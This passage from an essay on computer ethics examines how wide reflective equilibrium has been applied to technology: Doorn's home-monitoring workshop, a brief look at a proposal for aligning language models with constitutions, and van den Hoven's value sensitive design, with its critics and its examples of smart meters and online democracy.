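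A powerful member might still pressure the others into agreeing. To guard against this, Doorn adopted two norms from the philosophers Ibo van de Poel and Sjoerd Zwart. The norm of inclusiveness requires that everyone with a reasonable stake take part or have a representative, and that people feel free to make unwelcome points. Under the norm of reflective learning, members should question their own aims and recognise that others may reasonably see things differently.

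### The trial in a home-monitoring project

Doorn tried the procedure in a project to develop sensors for home monitoring of patients with a chronic lung disease. Twelve small and medium-sized companies took part, along with several universities, two industrial research institutes and a research centre for rehabilitation technology. After observing the project for several months, Doorn interviewed 13 representatives of the partners. From the interviews she drew up a list of eight moral issues, such as how secure the system had to be, who could see the data and who should start a public debate about whether such monitoring is desirable.

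Eight participants then attended a workshop in a room with equipment for anonymous discussion and voting. According to Doorn, they completed a 20-item questionnaire about their general moral outlook as a measure of their background theories. They then assigned each issue to one of the project's activities, such as software research or clinical experiments, or placed it outside the project. Using activities instead of people was meant to keep participants from blaming their colleagues. After discussing what makes someone responsible, they assigned the issues again and said whether they thought the result was fair.

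In the first round, the participants spread the tasks widely. In the second, they gave more tasks to the project's management and the clinical partners, and they brought into the project most of the issues that some participants had previously placed outside it. Most participants said the workshop had made them more aware of certain moral issues. Soon afterwards, the team met to plan clinical experiments in more detail.

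Doorn considered the convergence genuine and not a result of group pressure, because the participants had voted anonymously. Anonymity protects junior researchers from their seniors, but people may still move towards the opinion they hear most often. They may also find it easy to agree that management should do something, since they then have less to do themselves. Several participants had argued in terms of a fair workload.

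Doorn acknowledged that she could not separate the effect of WRE from the effect of holding a workshop. A comparison with a team that discussed the same issues without the WRE structure would have helped. She also found no correlation between participants' moral outlooks and how they assigned the tasks. With only eight participants, this is weak evidence that background theories make no difference, but it does not support the idea that participants reached their answers by reasoning from those theories.

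### Difficulties in applying the method to technology

Three difficulties have received little attention from ethicists who recommend WRE for practical problems, and Doorn's trial illustrates all of them. One is getting from an abstract background theory to a moral principle people can apply. The questionnaire classified a person as an "absolutist" if she believed in universal moral rules and took an idealistic view of the consequences of actions. The team cannot tell from this whether the software researchers or the project's managers should decide how secure the system must be. For that, it needs a more specific principle, perhaps that whoever understands a risk best should deal with it, and an argument connecting that principle to the background theory.

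It is also difficult to include everyone who matters and give them a real chance to influence the result. No patients took part in the workshop, although the system would record what they did at home. Doorn thought it would be enough for someone to represent their interests, but then the team has to decide who can speak for them. An ethicist who works with engineers also has power over the result, because she chooses the questions and defines the terms. Doorn limited her own influence by discussing only moral issues that the engineers had raised themselves. This respected their views, but it excluded any issue that none of them had noticed.

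One way to include more people is to use data on public opinion. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* proposes combining such data with ethical theory, so that policymakers neither follow the strongest public intuitions nor ignore them. The proposal starts from Rawls and parallels van den Hoven's work rather than applying it. A survey can reach patients who would never attend a workshop. But respondents may not have thought about the question before, so researchers cannot assume that their answers are considered judgments.

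The remaining difficulty is telling whether a group has reached an equilibrium. The participants in Doorn's workshop all seemed to regard the final distribution as a consensus, but some thought it made ethics a joint task and others thought it made the clinical partners or the managers responsible for coordinating the work. Doorn concluded that one could not straightforwardly call the result an overlapping consensus or a set of individual equilibria. To find out, she would have had to ask each participant how the distribution fitted their judgments, principles and background theories, and check whether they still accepted it after considering the strongest objections.

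### A proposal for language models

Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, applies the method to large language models, AI systems that learn from vast amounts of text to produce text. Brophy takes the method from Rawls and Daniels, so the paper is another parallel to van den Hoven's argument.

Developers train these models to behave acceptably, partly by having people rate their answers. Some also use a "constitution", a written list of principles that a model uses to evaluate and revise its answers. Brophy compares the ratings to considered judgments and the repeated rounds of training to the search for equilibrium. The main criticism is that developers may treat the constitution as fixed. They change the model to fit the principles, but someone using WRE would also revise principles that gave bad results in particular cases. Brophy also recommends getting feedback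 from more varied groups of people and using several constitutions.

The comparison is loose in one important respect, because Brophy counts the constitution sometimes as a set of moral principles and sometimes as a background theory. Daniels wanted background theories to provide a separate check on principles, which a document cannot do if it also contains the principles being checked. Brophy also acknowledges that a language model has no moral beliefs to revise, so its designers have to do the reflecting. They face the same questions as Doorn's engineers about whom to include and how to tell when they have reached an equilibrium.

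## From justified judgments to design requirements

Doorn's engineers discussed their sensors while they could still change them. Computer ethicists had more often taken a system as given and asked how people should use it. Van den Hoven came to think that ethicists should help design technology as well as judge it, and this changed what he wanted from a method.

### Values hidden in computer systems

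Brey had already argued in 2000 that ethicists often start too late. He accepted that they apply and develop moral theory and clarify concepts, but he thought Moor had overlooked another task. Moor described ethicists as filling policy vacuums, which suggests that somebody has already noticed a problem. But many systems affect people's privacy or freedom without anyone noticing, because the technology is too complex or too few people understand it. Brey called the work of uncovering these effects disclosive computer ethics.

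One example comes from the computer scientist Batya Friedman and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who studied bias in computer systems in the 1990s. A database that matches organ donors with patients may list candidates over several screens. If doctors usually choose from the first screen, the system favours the patients who appear there. A hospital could have an excellent policy on who should receive an organ and still treat some patients unfairly because of the screen layout.

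Brey divided research into three levels. At the disclosure level, philosophers, computer scientists and social scientists examine a system with a loose, everyday idea of a value such as privacy. At the theoretical level, philosophers refine the theory of that value. At the application level, they evaluate the system and weigh principles against considered judgments. Disclosure helps people form those judgments, since a doctor who has never thought about the order of the screens is poorly informed about how fair the system is.

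All this assumes that a system can favour a value whatever its users intend. Brey (2009), in *Values in Technology and Disclosive Computer Ethics*, defended this assumption against the common objection that technology is neutral because no single effect is common to all its uses. A hammer, for example, can drive nails, flatten dough or kill someone. Brey replied that some uses are central. People can use a petrol car as a barricade or a museum piece, but manufacturers keep making cars because people drive them, so driving is a central use, and it normally burns fuel and pollutes the air. On Brey's definition, a system has an embedded value if it tends to promote that value in all its central uses. Software that contains spyware has an embedded disvalue, because it harms privacy in all its typical uses.

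### Bringing ethics in early

Van den Hoven drew a practical conclusion from the same idea. According to Himma and Tavani's introduction to *The Handbook of Information and Computer Ethics* (2008), his chapter in the book surveyed the main positions on method in applied ethics, then sketched a proposal to make moral values part of technological design from its early stages. He wanted a method "different from what we have seen thus far in applied ethics" but saw no need for "cataclysmic re-conceptualizations". The proposal assumes that people can build values into the things they make, including laws, institutions and incentive structures as well as machines.

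The next chapter in the handbook, by Friedman, Peter Kahn and Alan Borning, presents value sensitive design, an approach that takes account of human values throughout the design of technology. It combines conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. For example, a team that wants a web browser to respect informed consent has to work out what consent requires, find out what users understand about the files websites store on their computers, and see what it can make the browser do.

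Van den Hoven adopted the name for his own approach and called the early attention to values "front-loading ethics". An example in his *ICT and Value Sensitive Design* (2007) shows why timing matters. Planners use mapping software that calculates which way water flows across a landscape. The calculation fails at hollows in the ground, so the programmers had the software fill them in. But many of these hollows are isolated wetlands, home to species that live in few other places. The programmers had not foreseen that these wetlands would vanish from the maps planners use to decide where to build. An ethicist who joins the debate when the council considers a building permit may never learn that there was a wetland on the site.

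Van den Hoven presented this approach as the latest stage in the history of ethics. Philosophers in the early twentieth century mostly studied the meaning of moral terms. In the 1960s many turned to practical questions such as war and civil rights. He thought some were now turning to design, and he traced this back to Rawls, whose principles of justice are meant for designing society's basic institutions. Engineers had meanwhile moved from building computers with little thought for users to treating users' values as reasons for design choices. In *The need for a value-sensitive design of communication infrastructures*, Manders-Huits and van den Hoven (2009) called these developments the "Design Turn" in ethics and the "Value Turn" in technology.

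### From moral theory to specification

In the 2010 chapter, van den Hoven added a "design vacuum" to the policy and conceptual vacuums that Moor had described. People may not know which system to make or which lines of code to write. To fill this vacuum, he proposed a sequence that leads from moral theory to engineering:

1. A high-level moral theory, such as utilitarianism or Kant's ethics, emphasises one type of value.
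2. A mid-level theory makes it more specific and easier to test against facts about people and institutions.
3. Conceptual reconstruction gives a precise meaning to a concept that technology has made unclear.
4. The reconstructed concept becomes an architectural principle, which guides the overall structure of a system.
5. Engineers treat that principle as a non-functional requirement, meaning a quality the system must have, such as security, in contrast to a task it must perform.
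6. They break the requirement down into specifications for particular functions.

His examples of mid-level theories are Rawls's theory of justice, which he considers broadly Kantian; Posner's economic theory of law, which is broadly utilitarian; and the capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which is broadly Aristotelian and focuses on what people are actually able to do and be. Such theories also indicate what empirical research is needed before applying them. Van den Hoven returned to the example of violent computer games and thought the capability approach captured the parents' worry, because a player who trains himself to be insensitive to suffering may fail to develop a capacity that a good human life requires. Psychologists can investigate whether games have this effect.

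Before applying any theory, an ethicist must understand the field. Van den Hoven called this "ground preparation", a term he took from Bernard Gert and K. Danner Clouser, and suggested that it may be the essence of applied ethics. Part of it is conceptual reconstruction, for which he used Rawls's distinction between a concept and a conception. Most people share the concept of justice, but utilitarians and Rawls have different conceptions of what justice requires. People can use a term such as "cyber community" without noticing that they lack a conception of it. Van den Hoven compared using the term to taking out a mortgage on an analysis that nobody has yet provided. The missing conception may do no harm in conversation, but a programmer has to decide exactly what the system will do.

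### Three kinds of online democracy

Van den Hoven's main example is online democracy, which governments were spending large amounts of public money on. On a direct conception of democracy, citizens decide questions themselves, so the government should invest in online voting. Deliberative and participatory conceptions require citizens to discuss and share ideas, which takes completely different technology. On the philosopher Philip Pettit's contestatory conception, citizens must be able to challenge government decisions, so they need access to relevant information and effective ways to protest online.

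Van den Hoven does not follow the example to the last step, but an invented case shows how one might. Suppose a city is commissioning a website for planning decisions and adopts the contestatory conception. Its architectural principle is that anyone affected by a decision can see the grounds for it and object. The corresponding non-functional requirement is that decisions be open to challenge. The specifications might then require the site to publish every application six weeks before the decision, notify every address within 200 metres, and block final approval until a named official has answered each objection.

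The sequence does not establish that the city should choose the contestatory conception, but wide reflective equilibrium could help it decide. A councillor might at first favour online votes on every application because she believes the majority should decide. She then considers a case in which most residents vote for a tower that would leave one family without daylight, and she judges that the family should at least be able to make the council answer its objections. She also learns that few people vote on small applications. Together, these considerations might lead her to a different conception of democracy.

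She might have to revise it again once the site is running. If wealthy owners file hundreds of objections to delay cheap housing, the city could change the specification, or the councillor could ask whether her conception of democracy gives too much power to people with time to complain. Van den Hoven's summary of the sequence describes only the path from theory to specification. Taken alone, it looks rather like the engineering view of ethics that he rejected earlier in the chapter.

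He partly answers this in a footnote that cites Henry Richardson, who defended specifying norms as a middle ground between deducing a verdict and balancing values against each other. Specifying a norm adds content to it. "Six weeks" does not follow from the concept of democracy, or even from Pettit's conception, and a city could defend four weeks or eight. In a chapter summarised by the Delft Design for Values Institute, Peter Kroes and Ibo van de Poel make a similar point about measuring values in design. Physicists can measure temperature objectively because well-tested theories support the procedure. No such theories support a measure of privacy or democracy, so choosing one takes a further value judgment. The later steps in van den Hoven's sequence therefore need moral justification as much as the earlier ones. Kroes and van de Poel think that technical codes and standards can still help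 people reach a justified consensus.

### The trolley problem as a design fault

Ethicists often test theories on dilemmas, and the best known is the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will kill five people tied to a railway track unless a bystander pulls a lever to divert it onto another track, where it will kill one. Philosophers ask whether the bystander may pull the lever. Van den Hoven observes that engineers often call this a stupid piece of infrastructure and say that somebody should have designed it differently.

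He concedes that proposing a better railway does not answer the moral question the case is meant to isolate. But he considers it a good reply for anybody who wants to prevent deaths. In real life, a dilemma results from many earlier decisions, and an ethicist who studies only the final choice ignores the point at which people could have avoided it. He draws on the philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus, who held that people have a higher-order obligation to act so that they can meet all their other obligations.

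Van den Hoven then connects design to his earlier account of justification by asking how people can change the world in the direction "in which our moral beliefs – held in wide reflective equilibrium – point". On this account, people work out what to aim for through reflection, and design puts them in a position to achieve it.

The two tasks are harder to separate than this suggests, because designers also face dilemmas. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, gives the example of a car that should be both safe and sustainable. A lighter car uses less energy, but reducing its weight makes it harder to include airbags and anti-lock brakes. The engineers cannot say that somebody should have designed the situation differently, since they are the ones designing it. They can look for a lighter airbag, but until they find one they have to decide how much safety to give up to save energy.

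### Moral specifications and the duty to innovate

In *Ethics for the Digital Age*, van den Hoven (2017) called the results of the last step in his sequence "moral specs". These are specific features that engineers can treat like any other requirement, and he argued that designers should reach them by breaking down values such as privacy. His main example is a Dutch plan to install a smart electricity meter in every home. The meters would have helped electricity companies predict and reduce peaks in demand, but they could take a reading every seven seconds. With some effort, someone could have used the readings to tell which film a household had watched. The upper house of parliament rejected the plan on data protection grounds after it had been in development for years. It also rejected a national system of electronic patient records, on which the country had spent an estimated 300 million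 euros.

Van den Hoven thought these problems would probably not have arisen if the engineers had taken privacy seriously from the start. He cited work by computer scientists on billing and metering methods that protect privacy. Their existence supports his claim that the design partly caused the conflict between privacy and efficiency. It does not show that a better meter would have won approval, since politicians and the public might still have distrusted the companies.

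From cases like this he derived a duty to innovate. If present circumstances prevent people from meeting two obligations at once, and they can bring about an innovation that would let them meet both later, they ought to do so. He added that this duty, unusually, does not imply that they can succeed. This fits poorly with the principle, which applies only where people *can* bring about the innovation. A duty to try would be more consistent. The principle also sets no limit on cost, so it needs a criterion for when the money would do more good elsewhere.

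He also considered the objections that building values into technology is moralistic and that people disagree too much about values for anyone to justify doing it. He replied that no technology is neutral. If designers avoid the subject, commercial pressure and routine will determine which values their products favour. This is a good reason for designers to discuss values openly, but it gives them no way to choose between proposed values.

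Van de Poel groups the several current variants of this approach under the name design for values. Designers identify the people a product will affect and the values at stake, make those values more precise, deal with conflicts between them, test prototypes and monitor the product in use. Van de Poel's account of privacy closely parallels van den Hoven's example of democracy. If privacy means secrecy, a health app should collect as little personal data as possible and delete it after a time. If it means control, users need settings that let them decide who sees what and change their minds later. If it means that information should flow only where appropriate, so that a doctor sees medical data but an employer does not, designers must establish the norms for each context and then build them into the app.

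Van de Poel also describes a "values hierarchy" that runs from values through norms to design requirements. Designers can also work upwards, starting from a requirement and asking what it is for. This adds some of the two-way movement that van den Hoven's sequence lacked. But few projects have followed the whole process with several values and a systematic evaluation afterwards, and van de Poel says there is still no good method for checking that a finished design embodies the values its designers intended.

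### How much of this comes from the argument of 1997

Van den Hoven himself explicitly links wide reflective equilibrium to the turn to design in his 2010 chapter. His concern with public justification also continues in a new form. In 1997 he wanted people to be able to justify their moral judgments to one another. In an undated abstract, *Values, Design and Information Technology*, he wanted the makers of a system to be able to "demonstrate and attest" that it has the moral qualities they claim for it.

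But the case for design does not depend on accepting wide reflective equilibrium. Van den Hoven argued for value sensitive design in 2007 and 2017 without mentioning the method. A utilitarian who thinks that principles need no support from considered judgments could agree with him about the wetlands and the smart meters.

Value sensitive design did not grow out of the 1997 article either. In his 2007 paper, van den Hoven traced the approach to Friedman, Nissenbaum and other researchers on computing in the mid-1990s, to lawyers who noticed that software regulates behaviour much as law does, and to Dutch and Canadian data protection officials who wanted systems to enforce privacy rules automatically. Reflective equilibrium does appear in current work at Delft. Van de Poel suggests examining stakeholders' values through collective moral deliberation, but for this he cites a 2010 article he wrote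 with Sjoerd Zwart. Doorn's use of the 1997 article is better evidence of direct influence, though she was van den Hoven's doctoral student.

His writing on design has had a more visible effect. *Refining Value Sensitive Design* and *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies*, both from 2020, cite him for the idea of proactively integrating ethics into design. Delft's record for *Moral Methodology and Information Technology* lists 40 citations, but the count does not show whether they cite the chapter for its account of justification or its proposals for design.

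### Whether value sensitive design lacks an ethical theory

Noëmi Manders-Huits, who had written about value sensitive design with van den Hoven, became one of its main critics. In a conference paper, Manders-Huits and Sollie argued that the approach seems to derive what is right from the values the public happens to hold. This risks the naturalistic fallacy, here the mistake of inferring what ought to be from what is. Designers could then describe people's values but would have no basis for criticising them. Manders-Huits and Sollie concluded that value sensitive design needs a "complementary ethical theory" to evaluate technologies and justify the requirements that designers impose.

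For example, a company might survey the users of a home-rental website and find that most want to see a photograph of anyone who asks to rent from them. The survey shows that they value the photographs, but some may want to use them to turn away people of another race, and a designer needs a reason to refuse the request.

Van de Poel agrees that stakeholders' values may not be morally good, though he notes that other critics have made almost the opposite complaint, that design for values relies too much on universal values. He does not want it to adopt a single moral theory, because people disagree about values and are uncertain about morality. Van den Hoven's value pluralism leads to the same conclusion.

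Wide reflective equilibrium could support criticism without that commitment. A designer who used it would treat the survey answers as initial judgments. She would ask whether the users were well informed and had nothing to gain, test their answers against principles of fair treatment, and consider evidence about how landlords use photographs. She could then reject the majority's preference for reasons she could explain to them. Manders-Huits later moved some way in this direction. According to the review *Ethics and Values in Design*, she and Michael Zimmer held that designers should base their choices on well-considered ethical judgments that cohere with their views about how the world is best served.

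The method is less helpful with trade-offs, which critics also want an ethical theory to justify. Following it, the car's engineers would look for principles and background theories that bear on safety and energy use, but they still wouldn't know how heavy the car should be. Van de Poel lists several ways to handle such conflicts. Engineers can put the values on a common scale, set a minimum for each, specify one of the values differently so that the requirements no longer clash, or look for a new design. Specifying a value differently resembles reflective equilibrium, in which people revise a norm because of its consequences in a particular case. If engineers set minimums, someone has to justify them.

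A mid-level theory could supply more content. *Capability Sensitive Design* proposes the capability approach, which van den Hoven had already included in his sequence. Designers would then have an ethical theory, as Manders-Huits wanted, and could use wide reflective equilibrium to decide whether to accept it. But people who reflect carefully may still accept different theories, and this disagreement is harder to leave unresolved in design. Iseda's supporter and opponent of e-mail monitoring can each keep their own view, but engineers have to choose how often a smart meter sends its readings. They can let each household choose, as van den Hoven suggested for some features, but they still have to pick the default setting, which most people may never change.

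For this reason, some writers have turned from theories to procedures for reaching agreement. In *Bringing Discourse Ethics to Value Sensitive Design*, Yetim (2011) proposes that participants settle differences over values and norms by deliberating together. Van de Poel suggests looking for an overlapping consensus on design requirements, as Doorn did for the division of tasks. He warns that a negotiated compromise may reflect the views of the most powerful stakeholders and neglect future generations, who cannot take part in the negotiation.
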